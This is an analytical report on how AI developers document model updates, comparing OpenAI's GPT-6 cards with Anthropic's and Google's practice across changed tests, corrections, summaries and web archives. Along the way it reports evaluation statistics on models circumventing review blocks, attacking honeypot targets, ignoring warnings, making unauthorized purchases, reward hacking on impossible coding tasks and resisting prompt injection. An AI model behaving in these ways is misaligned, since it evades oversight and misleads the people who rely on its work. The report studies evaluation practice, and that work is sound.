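| Honeypot | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| Missing search tool | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 77.8%* |
| Missing search tool | GPT-6 Astra | – | 1.6%* |

The new runs let readers compare the GPT-6 models with one another and with their predecessors on the same version of each test. The card also keeps the old results, so readers can estimate the effect of the update. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose by 2.3 points on Auto-Review and 4.2 points on the honeypot. If OpenAI used the same snapshot and settings, those increases come only from the changed tests and chance. OpenAI does not state the number of runs, so readers cannot separate the two causes. Astra never failed, so its results don't show whether the tests became harder.

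Results from different parts of the card are no longer comparable. On the updated Auto-Review test, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to get around the block in 4.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.3%, a gap of 3 points. The main text gives Sol's rate as 5%, but that figure comes from a different version of the test. Comparing Luna's 4.3% with it would make the two models look almost the same.

The results for the missing search tool may have changed more than "slightly updated" suggests. In the main text, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 10 times Astra's. The dots appendix gives 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost 49, so at least one rate must have changed a lot. In the first version, Astra's rate was about 8% if Sol's was already close to 77.8%, or Sol's was about 16% if Astra's was already 1.6%.

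In the announcement, OpenAI reported a third honeypot result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model attacked the forbidden target 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.4% and 59.6% in the two parts of the card. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Astra made no such attacks, so the main conclusion is the same with all three figures, but a writer who quotes one of them needs to name the document and section.

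OpenAI also calls two of the tests "Respecting Auto-Review" and "Respecting Warnings" in the card's headings, but "Circumventing Auto-Review" and "Circumventing Warnings" in the September 22 note. The baseline is easier to identify because OpenAI specified in the announcement that "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the version for developers, Codex and ChatGPT Work, rather than the slightly different one in ChatGPT's chat service.

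Readers can roughly compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol on simulated internal coding work, although OpenAI did not print this comparison. The Astra run covered 54,218 tasks and the GPT-6 Sol run covered 50,319. Both runs used GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline, and its rate of serious flags was nearly the same in each (0.135% and 0.131%), so the two sets of tasks seem about equally difficult. Astra had 34 serious flags (0.063%) and GPT-6 Sol had 42 (0.083%), a difference small enough to be chance.

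### Two retired prompt-injection tests

In July, OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on two sets of prompt injections. One set, Connectors, hides malicious instructions in the output of connected tools. The other, Search and Function-Calling, has stronger attacks. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card "because they are saturated by recent models". The table gives the July scores, where 1 means the model resisted every attack.

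| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

OpenAI's explanation is right for Connectors, which no longer distinguished between the models, but it doesn't fit the other test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the attacks in that test and Luna failed more than 10%, so a better model had room to improve. The test may also have distinguished between models of the same generation. Terra's lead of 0.049 over Luna would be statistically significant if each model had faced at least about 230 independent attacks, but OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks.

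Astra may well have saturated the Search and Function-Calling test. On hidden instructions written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, OpenAI reports an improvement from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. A similar drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 9% failure rate on Search and Function-Calling would have given Astra a score of about 0.995. This is only an estimate, because the two tests use different attacks and OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of this kind.

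A score of 0.995 would have justified retiring the test after the Astra card, but not leaving the score out of the card. One more column would have completed the series that began with GPT-5.1. OpenAI gave readers a similar overlap when it replaced the Standard tests in 2025. The case for dropping the test was also weaker for the cheaper models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna only 19 days later, and readers cannot tell whether it fixed its predecessor's failures on these attacks.

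OpenAI's replacement test leaves less room for scores to improve than the one it dropped. The starting score of 96.23% already exceeds every July score on Search and Function-Calling, and OpenAI describes Astra's 99.99% against direct attacks as saturated. The advantage of an automated attacker is that OpenAI can keep making it stronger, whereas a fixed set of attacks only gets easier for newer models. But each stronger attacker is a new test, so OpenAI will have to retest older models to keep the scores comparable.

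Prompt injection remained a problem in outside testing. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks against Astra with its safeguards in place and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test still clearly separated the two models, but its results cannot be used to continue OpenAI's older series of results.

### The Sol, Luna and dots appendices

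Most tests in the July card also appear in the Astra card and in the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but their scores are not necessarily comparable.

| Test | GPT-5.6 card, July | Astra card, main text | Sol and Luna appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of policy violations in ChatGPT | Sol only | No | No |
| Harmful requests with images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
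| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | No | New | Yes |
| Connectors; Search and Function-Calling | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Prompt injection by GPT-Red | Added August 3 | Yes | Yes |
| HealthBench | Yes | Yes, corrected September 22 | Yes |
| Auto-Review, warnings and honeypot | No | New | Updated versions |

Even the Production Benchmarks changed slightly. In July their metric, not_unsafe, covered only the model's output. In September OpenAI called it the "safe completion rate" and defined it to cover the model's "response and actions". OpenAI did not say whether the wider definition affected any scores.

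The missing forecast is a larger loss. OpenAI promised in July to prioritize checking its forecasts, but the Astra card's content safety chapter has neither a forecast for Astra nor a check of the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation of coding tasks is no substitute, because it uses only OpenAI's internal traffic and measures different behavior.

The appendix for Sol and Luna is detailed, with 95% confidence intervals for every model on the new jailbreak test. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-6 Luna resisted 73.8% of attacks (69.1% to 77.9%) and Astra resisted 97.3% (95.6% to 98.7%), so the difference is clearly more than chance. But the appendix leaves out the main text's outside tests by Gray Swan, Apollo and the AI Security Institute, so readers have only OpenAI's own results for the two cheaper models.

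It also depends on the July card. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts and referred readers to that card for a description of them. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological capability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. The accompanying table has scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers must look elsewhere to check the comparison.

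A week later OpenAI added the appendix on dots. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working over long periods, so OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with simulated deadlines of up to a year. Astra ignored warnings in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% with a one-year deadline. OpenAI cautioned that the lower rate may reflect less effort on the task rather than more respect for warnings.

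Some of the dots results resemble earlier ones but measure something else. In the main text, Astra caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 3.0% of workplace tasks when it had OpenAI's rules on asking for confirmation. The corresponding rate in the dots appendix is 0.84%, but this doesn't show that dots are safer than Astra in other products, because the second figure comes from a harder selection of tasks and counts only severe misalignment. The fair comparison is with Astra in Codex, which had a similarly low rate when OpenAI ran it on this newer version of the evaluation.

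The appendix also introduces tests that could serve as baselines for later versions of dots. In one, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, or 91.8%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so a later version would have to score much lower before readers could be confident of a decline.

### One model, several documents

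After September, OpenAI published further documents on the GPT-6 family separately. It published two on GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October, and by late November it had also listed a GPT-6.1 Terra addendum to the Astra card and a full system card for GPT-6 Cyber. A new model in the family might therefore get an appendix, an addendum or its own card, and readers can't predict which from its name.

The title of the October 29 addendum on Luna refers to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card". This is probably the appendix near the end of the Astra card, where OpenAI documented Luna in September, but someone looking for that title would not expect to find it in another model's card.

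GPT-6.1 Terra is harder to compare with a predecessor. The September appendix introduced Sol and Luna but no GPT-6 Terra, so the previous Terra model is GPT-5.6 Terra. The Astra card includes GPT-5.6 Terra in the health results and the workplace tests, where it caused misaligned outcomes less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (13.5% against 18.8% without the confirmation rules). The appendix's tables on jailbreaks, dangerous biology requests and cybersecurity refusals omit GPT-5.6 Terra, so comparing the two Terra models on those tests requires new runs of the older one.

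The next table shows how many documents a reader needs, through October, for the models' test results, the safeguards and the original descriptions of the tests.

| Model | Documents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Astra card, GPT-5.6 card, October update | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Astra card, GPT-5.6 card, October update, October 29 addendum | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Its addendum, Astra card, GPT-5.6 card | 3 |

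Anyone comparing GPT-6 Sol or Luna with the versions that ChatGPT users had been chatting with also needs the August document on GPT-5.6. For Astra, the current card and the July card are enough to follow the present results. Readers who want to reconstruct what OpenAI first published also need the launch announcement and the separate safety overview, though these don't include the deleted plot or three of the four original health scores.

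OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 in November. The company has warned about comparing scores across cards, so Astra's September results are a reliable baseline for the new models only where the new card's tables include Astra.

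## How Anthropic and Google document updated models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has many of the same difficulties as OpenAI. It publishes addenda, revises its cards after release and keeps a living page of summaries. It has also changed its tests, found errors in old baselines and redefined a risk threshold. In several respects, though, it keeps better records of these changes than OpenAI does.

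### The Claude Opus 4.1 addendum

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4, and published a 22-page *System Card Addendum* (2025) for it instead of a full card. The Claude 4 card, which covers Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, has 122 pages by the Future of Life Institute's count.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it decides how much testing and protection a model needs, requires a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model meets that standard if automated tests suggest at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), or if six months of further training and other improvements have accumulated. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but still ran automated tests to track progress and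 check its assumptions.

Anthropic compares an updated model with the last model it assessed in full, so a series of small updates will eventually require a new full assessment. But this rule applies only to dangerous capabilities, so it does not explain why Anthropic also shortened its tests of refusals and alignment. For alignment, Anthropic relied on its expectation that Opus 4.1 would behave much like Opus 4 and looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts, so it could have missed a small decline.

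| Area | Repeated for Opus 4.1 | Left out or carried over from Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Single prompts, in English | Other languages, ambiguous requests, longer conversations |
| Jailbreaks | – | StrongReject |
| Computer use and coding agents | Misuse and prompt injection, without scores | – |
| Alignment | 1,160 simulated conversations, a blackmail scenario | Tests for deliberate underperformance, among others |
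| Biology | Automated tests | Trials with human participants, expert red-teaming |
| AI research and autonomy | Programming problems, one suite of research tasks | A second suite, a staff survey |
| Cybersecurity | Some of the hacking challenges | The other challenges |
| Outside assessments | – | Carried over |

Anthropic also applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Opus 4.1. It had released Opus 4 under this set of stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It found no sign that Opus 4.1 was approaching the next level.

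Anthropic published scores to support this kind of conclusion, which OpenAI did not do in its GPT-5.1 addendum three months later. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, below the 50% threshold, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4. It solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. It scored lower than Opus 4 on five of six AI research tasks, and results on the sixth were mixed. Anthropic attributed lower scores to normal fluctuation. This is plausible because several of these figures are the best result from many attempts. The scores support the claim that Opus 4.1 was not a major advance, but they are too noisy to measure a small one.

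The case for reusing the outside assessments is weaker. Anthropic wrote that the earlier assessments "remain relevant" because the update was incremental, and it did no new pre-release testing with government partners. The evidence that the update was incremental therefore came entirely from Anthropic.

### Two scores for Claude Opus 4

For its basic test of harmful requests, Anthropic reports the share of responses that are harmless. It expanded the test between May and August 2025, adding policy areas and replacing a few prompts, and ran the August version only in English. It also retested Opus 4. The table combines the addendum's results with those in the Claude 4 card.

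| Model | Claude 4 card, May | Addendum, August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.96% (±0.22) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% (±0.30) | 97.27% (±0.43) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 98.76% (±0.29) |

Without the re-run baseline, a reader would compare Opus 4.1's 98.76% with Opus 4's original 98.43% and find a gain of 0.33 points, which is within the margins of error. Opus 4 scored 1.16 points lower under the new test conditions, so the gain on the same test was 1.49 points. Opus 4.1 gave 55% fewer harmful responses than Opus 4 on that test.

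The May card also lists a score for Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards on. That score, 98.76%, is the same as Opus 4.1's in August, so anyone who used it as the baseline would conclude that nothing had changed.

In August, Anthropic did not retest Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that had done slightly better than Opus 4 in May, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4.1 had caught up with it. Anthropic still documented the two Opus models better than OpenAI usually documented its updates in 2025, because it described the changes to the test, retested Opus 4 and gave margins of error.

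Retesting also exposed a mistake in the original Claude 4 card's figures for reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task through a loophole, for example by writing code that prints the expected answer. One of Anthropic's tests gives the model impossible programming tasks and tells it not to cheat. In the original card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10%. In the addendum, it corrected these figures to 19% and 7%, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, which is slightly less than Opus 4's corrected rate but would have looked like a more than threefold increase over the original one.

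Opus 4.1 did one to three points worse than Opus 4 on four of the six measures in the addendum's reward hacking table, and better on the other two. The models' averages are the same because a five-point improvement in one training environment offsets most of the small declines. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use, which readers could not have concluded from the average alone.

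### Corrections to published cards

Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 card itself on September 2, 2025, four weeks after publishing the right figures in the addendum. It acknowledged this in the revised card's change log, where it named the test and referred readers to the addendum.

The revised Claude 4 card's log has no entry for a second error in the card that Anthropic reported in the addendum. The error was in the scores for two of five criteria in a test of evading safety checks at companies that make DNA. Either the error was still in the card in September, or Anthropic had fixed it without a note.

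Change logs have since become routine at Anthropic. The table gives examples of the entries.

| Card | Date of edit | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | October 10, 2025 | Corrected an author's name in a footnote |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Replaced a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores and corrected a statement about training data |
| Sonnet 4.6 | March 6, 2026 | Lowered two scores on a web research test |
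| Mythos Preview | April 8, 2026 | Removed a quotation that came from Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | June 3, 2026 | Changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 11, 2026 | Corrected model names on charts and rewrote the description of a safeguard |

Several of these edits affect comparisons. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 has public problems and a semi-private set that developers cannot train on. The chart that Anthropic replaced in the Opus 4.5 card showed scores on the public test set. Anthropic had also written that it trained the model only on the public training problems, but the training data included public test problems too. The old chart may therefore have shown scores on problems the model had already seen. The correction for Opus 4.8 changed no score, but a reader who tried to reproduce the result with a limit of a million tokens would have used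 the wrong settings.

The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is the best. BrowseComp, the web research test, asks for facts that are hard to find online. An improved detector found nine more cases in which the model had obtained an answer by unintended means. Anthropic gave the old score (74.72%) and the new one (74.01%), and explained that it had marked those nine answers wrong without rerunning the test. It also disclosed that, among the single-agent setups, it had checked only the best-scoring one. OpenAI's correction of GPT-6 Astra's health scores six months later had none of these details.

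Anthropic does not always give the old values. In the log for Opus 4.5, it described the mistake in the ARC-AGI-1 chart but did not list the scores it removed.

Claude Fable 5 has an automatic filter for requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic changed how the filter works within two days of publishing the model's card on June 9, 2026, and then rewrote the description of it throughout the card. According to the log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company kept some information about the filter's first version in the chapter on model welfare, because tests there had concerned that version, and removed a footnote that no longer applied. The revised card is the right one for current users, but anyone studying what Anthropic released on June 9 needs the original.

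### Where the old files are

Anthropic's server still has the original Sonnet 4.6 card, which has no change log, and the revised card is at a different address. Readers can compare the two files directly, which they cannot do with the first version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card.

Finding an old file is harder. Anthropic's file addresses are long strings of letters and digits that don't show the model or the date. The Claude 4 card did not seem to have a landing page when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in May 2025, so he linked directly to the PDF. The Fable 5 card has a landing page, which redirects to the published file, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by Bike4Mind, a company that keeps its own copy of the 319-page card. A citation to the file itself is more likely to lead to the version the writer used, because a landing page like this will lead to whichever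 version is current.

Links to particular files can also lead readers to uncorrected versions. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic linked to the Claude 4 card at two different addresses. Anthropic's developer documentation, which lists cards back to Claude 3, still used one of them in spring 2026. Unless Anthropic has replaced the file at that address, developers who followed the link found a version from before the September correction, with the incorrect figure of 5%.

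Cover dates have become more precise. The 2025 cards for Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave only a month, while those for Sonnet 4.6 and several later models give a full date. A revised card keeps its original cover date, as OpenAI's Astra card does.

### The Transparency Hub

Anthropic says transparency is essential to building trust and accountability. It launched its Transparency Hub with figures on banned accounts and government requests for data, and information about model testing. In the version last updated on June 3, 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared one model summary (Anthropic, 2025).

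By October 2, 2026, Anthropic's page had a separate summary for each recent model (Anthropic, 2026). New summaries do not replace those of earlier models, so the page is less likely than OpenAI's old hub to lose a result when a new model comes out. But Anthropic highlights different tests for different models.

| Model | Release | Examples of highlighted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Child safety, suicide and self-harm |
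| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Self-harm, prompt injection, honesty |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Writing software exploits, protein design |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Disordered eating, attempts to leave a test environment |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Political even-handedness, honesty |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Elections, harmful tasks for agents, prompt injection |

Anthropic's model summaries help someone who wants to know what was notable about one model, but they make it hard to follow a test from model to model. In Haiku 5.5's summary, Anthropic reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 7.1% of cases on a prompt injection benchmark, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The same paragraph gives 1.0% for Opus 5.5, a result missing from Opus 5.5's own summary.

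The summaries also differ in which basic facts they include. Opus 5's summary gives its knowledge cutoff date, the services that offer it and the hardware behind it. The summaries for the newer models leave these out.

A summary contains much less than the card it summarizes. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes five honesty tests and cites the card section for each, but gives the model's score for only one. When asked to summarize work in which it had hidden changes from a grader, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. For the other four tests, Anthropic says only whether the model did better or worse than Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.5, so readers must open the card to see by how much. These comparisons are still useful, and Anthropic includes unfavorable ones. For example, Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5, and yielded more often to pressure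 to say something it believed was false.

The results for political even-handedness are more complete, and the size of the improvement depends on the setting. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% when developers used it without added instructions, 11.7 points above Sonnet 5's 86.2%. On Anthropic's own website, where both models follow standing instructions, it scored 99.0%, 3.3 points above Sonnet 5's 95.7%. Because Anthropic published both sets of scores, readers can separate a change in the model from the effect of its instructions.

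Other passages seem to have come from the cards without enough editing. In the description of an exploit test for Mythos 5.1, a university's name appears as "UC Santa 50 Barbara", probably because someone copied a page number along with the text. The summary for Fable 5.1 has a more confusing error. Under "Agentic Coding", Anthropic writes that "across both scenarios" a version of Mythos 5, the previous model, succeeded less often than Opus 4.8, but the summary does not describe the scenarios or give a result for the new model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, puts the full card at more than 200 pages, so few readers are likely to look up what the passage refers to.

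### Conclusions that depend on other models

In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic drew conclusions about the new model from an earlier one of about the same ability. In 2026 it often draws them from a more capable model, as OpenAI did when it cited o3 to defend releasing GPT-4.1 without a card. For example, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are below its higher risk thresholds because it considers them less capable than Opus 5.5.

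Anthropic has recognized two limits to the argument. It does not work for a model more capable than all its predecessors, so Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 directly on automated AI research, noting that it had not needed to do so for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The argument also does not work for alignment. Anthropic points out in Haiku 5.5's summary that a less capable model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend, and reports separate tests of that risk.

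A third limit is that a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic still judged Haiku 5.5 below the threshold for novel biological weapons, because it struggled to use the predictions and to complete longer research tasks.

The rankings are not always consistent. In Sonnet 5.5's summary, Anthropic estimates that the model's ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons is "similar to or below" that of Opus 5 and well below that of Opus 5.5. In Haiku 5.5's summary, it ranks Haiku "below" Opus 5 in this area but "well below" Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. The order matters because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards as Opus 5 rather than the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5. The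 inconsistency may only be loose wording, but the summaries include no scores that would settle it.

### Redefined thresholds

Anthropic has repeatedly found its models below the higher of its two thresholds for biological weapons. This conclusion looks stable from card to card, but the name and definition of the threshold have both changed.

| Document | Threshold | What a model would have to do | Conclusion |
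|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 | ASL-4 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programs | Below it |
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | CBRN-4 | Raise a second-tier state program to the level of a first-tier one | Below it, but less clearly than Anthropic would like |
| Fable 5 card, June 2026 | CB-2 | Take the place of scarce human experts in developing new weapons | Below it, but much less clearly than earlier models |

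Mowshowitz criticized the last change in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card. He objected that Anthropic had replaced a general test of whether a model could significantly help threat actors with a narrower test of whether it could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a revision when describing it in the policy, but a clarification when describing it in the card. Mowshowitz considered the new threshold strictly harder to reach and thought "clarification" was a poor description.

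The result for the next model may have depended on the wording. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but cannot substitute for most world-class experts. Under the older description, as Mowshowitz gives it, the model would seem to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic still added new biology filters to Fable 5 and said openly that it was concerned despite the formal result. But a reader who compares only the conclusions will see no change between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.

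Ratings of alignment risk are also hard to follow. In the body of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic calls this risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, but in the summary it calls the risk "low". Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 repeats the "very low" rating for Fable 5. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low in a separate risk report, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone who had read only the summary of the Fable 5 card would not notice this increase in the next Fable card, which also rates the risk as low.

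The August change came from something Anthropic learned about the kind of models it had already released, not from a new model, so earlier ratings were out of date as well. A card that isn't updated keeps the old rating, which is one reason to have a single risk report that covers all current models.

### Two names for one model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) confirms that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organizations must apply for access. OpenAI, by contrast, gave two models the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol.

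Readers can tell from the two names whether a result includes the safeguards, if the labels are right. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic promised to note throughout which of the two it had tested, but two days later it had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections.

Some results for Fable also depend on a third model. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model answers it instead. That was Opus 4.8 at launch, so a new Opus release would change some of the answers that Fable 5 users receive, even though Fable itself had not changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as that model's substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 as its substitute for biology. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 on such topics may therefore mainly compare Opus models and filters.

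On the same page, Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on more than a dozen tests, and states that the scores include safeguards unless otherwise noted. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one programming test, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 45.5% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes the cybersecurity scores to Mythos because Fable's safeguards would interfere. One row lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on a simulated hacking benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but these scores aren't comparable because, according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks.

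The model identifiers that developers use have become less informative. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* lists an identifier ending in 20250805, a date that identifies the snapshot. Fable 5.2's identifier is "claude-fable-5-2". Anthropic may use that name for only one version, but the name no longer shows which version it is.

A single card can also report results from more than one snapshot of a model. For Opus 4, Anthropic generally reported results from the model it released. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that many dangerous-capability results came from whichever snapshot had scored highest during training. Using the highest score is the cautious choice for deciding on safeguards, but it makes Opus 4.5 look more capable relative to Opus 4 than it would if both results came from released versions.

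The Fable 5.2 card continues some comparisons that do not depend on a fixed set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a trial in which expert teams worked on difficult biology problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Such estimates depend on the teams and graders as well as the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic had not said what number would cross it.

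### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental, but people were already using it and needed the same safety information regardless of the label.

Google also updated the model while it was in preview. On May 6 it released a new version and redirected the March preview's identifier, which contained the date 03-25, to that version. Developers who kept the old identifier to repeat a test would have tested the May version instead. The redirected identifier therefore indicated the wrong version, whereas Anthropic's identifier for Fable 5.2 has no date and doesn't indicate a version.

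When Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, it listed Google's model card as a source. The link in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* leads to a file named after the Google model, with no date or version number, so readers cannot tell from the name whether Google has replaced the file since then. If it has, readers who check Anthropic's comparison will find a different document from the one Anthropic used.

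## Archives, result databases and legal duties to keep old versions

Readers can recover an overwritten card only if someone kept a copy. The most likely place to find one is a web archive, such as the Internet Archive, whose software visits pages and saves dated copies called captures. A reader enters the card's address and opens the listed capture closest to the date in question. Forlini used captures to show that OpenAI had changed scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

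### Gaps in web archives

A capture records a page at one moment, so two matching captures don't prove that the page stayed the same between them. OpenAI changed five scores in the Astra announcement on launch day and later changed them back. Someone with only the first and last copies would conclude that OpenAI had left the scores alone, and that anyone who had quoted the temporary figures had made a mistake.

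Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, used pairs of archived captures to measure how often web pages change after researchers cite them. They took 1,059,742 references to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs, from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. For each reference, they searched 19 archives for the last capture before the article's publication and the first capture after it.

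| Result of the search | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No captures in any archive | 151,888 | 14% |
| No capture before publication | 99,169 | 9% |
| No capture after publication | 62,470 | 6% |
| Capture would not load | 66,079 | 6% |
| Captures before and after | 680,136 | 64% |

Jones and colleagues accepted a pair of captures of a cited page as evidence of what the author had cited only if the two texts closely matched. About 30% of all references had such a pair. For example, an article from August 15, 2009, cites the home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory. The page changed dramatically between the captures of May 8 and August 27 that year, so the captures don't show which version the author saw.

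The researchers then compared the reliable captures with the live pages and found that the content had changed for more than 75% of the references. Earlier studies that they cite found that, by 2014, about half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original content. In a sample from the UK Web Archive, about 60% of pages had disappeared or changed beyond recognition after two years.

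These rates may not apply to system cards. Archives probably visit a major developer's launch page more often than an old project site, but the developer may edit it several times in a day. Text similarity is also a poor measure of change in a document full of scores, because replacing 0.683 with 0.850 alters three characters and could reverse a conclusion.

An archived page can lack the numbers even if it was captured at the right time. Some pages load chart data from a separate file, or only after a visitor chooses a test, and the archive may save the surrounding text without the data. This is a particular risk for OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, where visitors selected which test to see. Services that save only text also lose images, so a text copy of the Astra card from before September 9 would not contain the plot that OpenAI removed that day.

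### PDFs, deposited copies and hashes

A PDF is usually the best thing to save because it keeps the text, tables and charts in one file, but it records only one version. The July 9 PDF of the GPT-5.6 card, for instance, lacks the tests that OpenAI added to the web version in August.

Developers can also deposit a card on arXiv, a public repository of research papers that numbers and dates every revision and keeps the earlier ones available. OpenAI deposited its GPT-4o card there in October 2024, more than two months after publishing it. A deposit gives readers a lasting version to cite, but it does not preserve any wording that the developer changed between publication and deposit.

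If the publisher no longer offers the original, readers have to decide whether to trust someone else's copy. A hash, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, can help. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same version. ConductAtlas (2026) publishes a hash for each version of the OpenAI pages it tracks.

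A matching hash does not show who published a file or when. Developers could mostly solve this by listing the hash of every PDF they release, including superseded ones, in a dated log. Bike4Mind, which hosts its own copy of Anthropic's Fable 5 card, could then prove its copy was authentic even if Anthropic had removed the original.

### A tracker on the wrong page

A change tracker visits a page regularly and alerts readers when its text has changed. ConductAtlas (2026) began monitoring a page called "GPT-5 System Card" on OpenAI's main website on July 6, 2026. By September 30 it had recorded 20 changes, or about one every four days. That total alone does not show how many of the changes revised OpenAI's safety claims about the year-old model.

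ConductAtlas described 15 of the 20 changes. In 11 of those 15, OpenAI had only replaced links to other articles. Two affected only the title at the top of the page, and two affected both the title and the links. For the five most recent changes, ConductAtlas gave the number of modified sentences but not what had changed.

The page that ConductAtlas was monitoring has only 13 sentences. It briefly introduces the model and has two buttons, one to read the system card and one to explore the data, which open in a new window. The card's tables and test descriptions are elsewhere, so OpenAI could rewrite a chapter of the card without changing the monitored page.

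The way the software divided the text made the alerts more confusing. The introduction ends with a sentence about OpenAI's precautionary approach to biological harm, and the list of recommended articles comes right after it. The software treated the two as one sentence, so each time OpenAI recommended a new article, the sentence about biological harm appeared as modified.

ConductAtlas rated all 15 described changes as low severity and usually explained that the safety content had not changed. But some summaries could mislead a hurried reader. On September 7, it reported that OpenAI had "removed a reference to a security incident article" from the GPT-5 System Card. The article, about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, had appeared in the list of recommended articles on August 27 and dropped out when OpenAI published newer ones.

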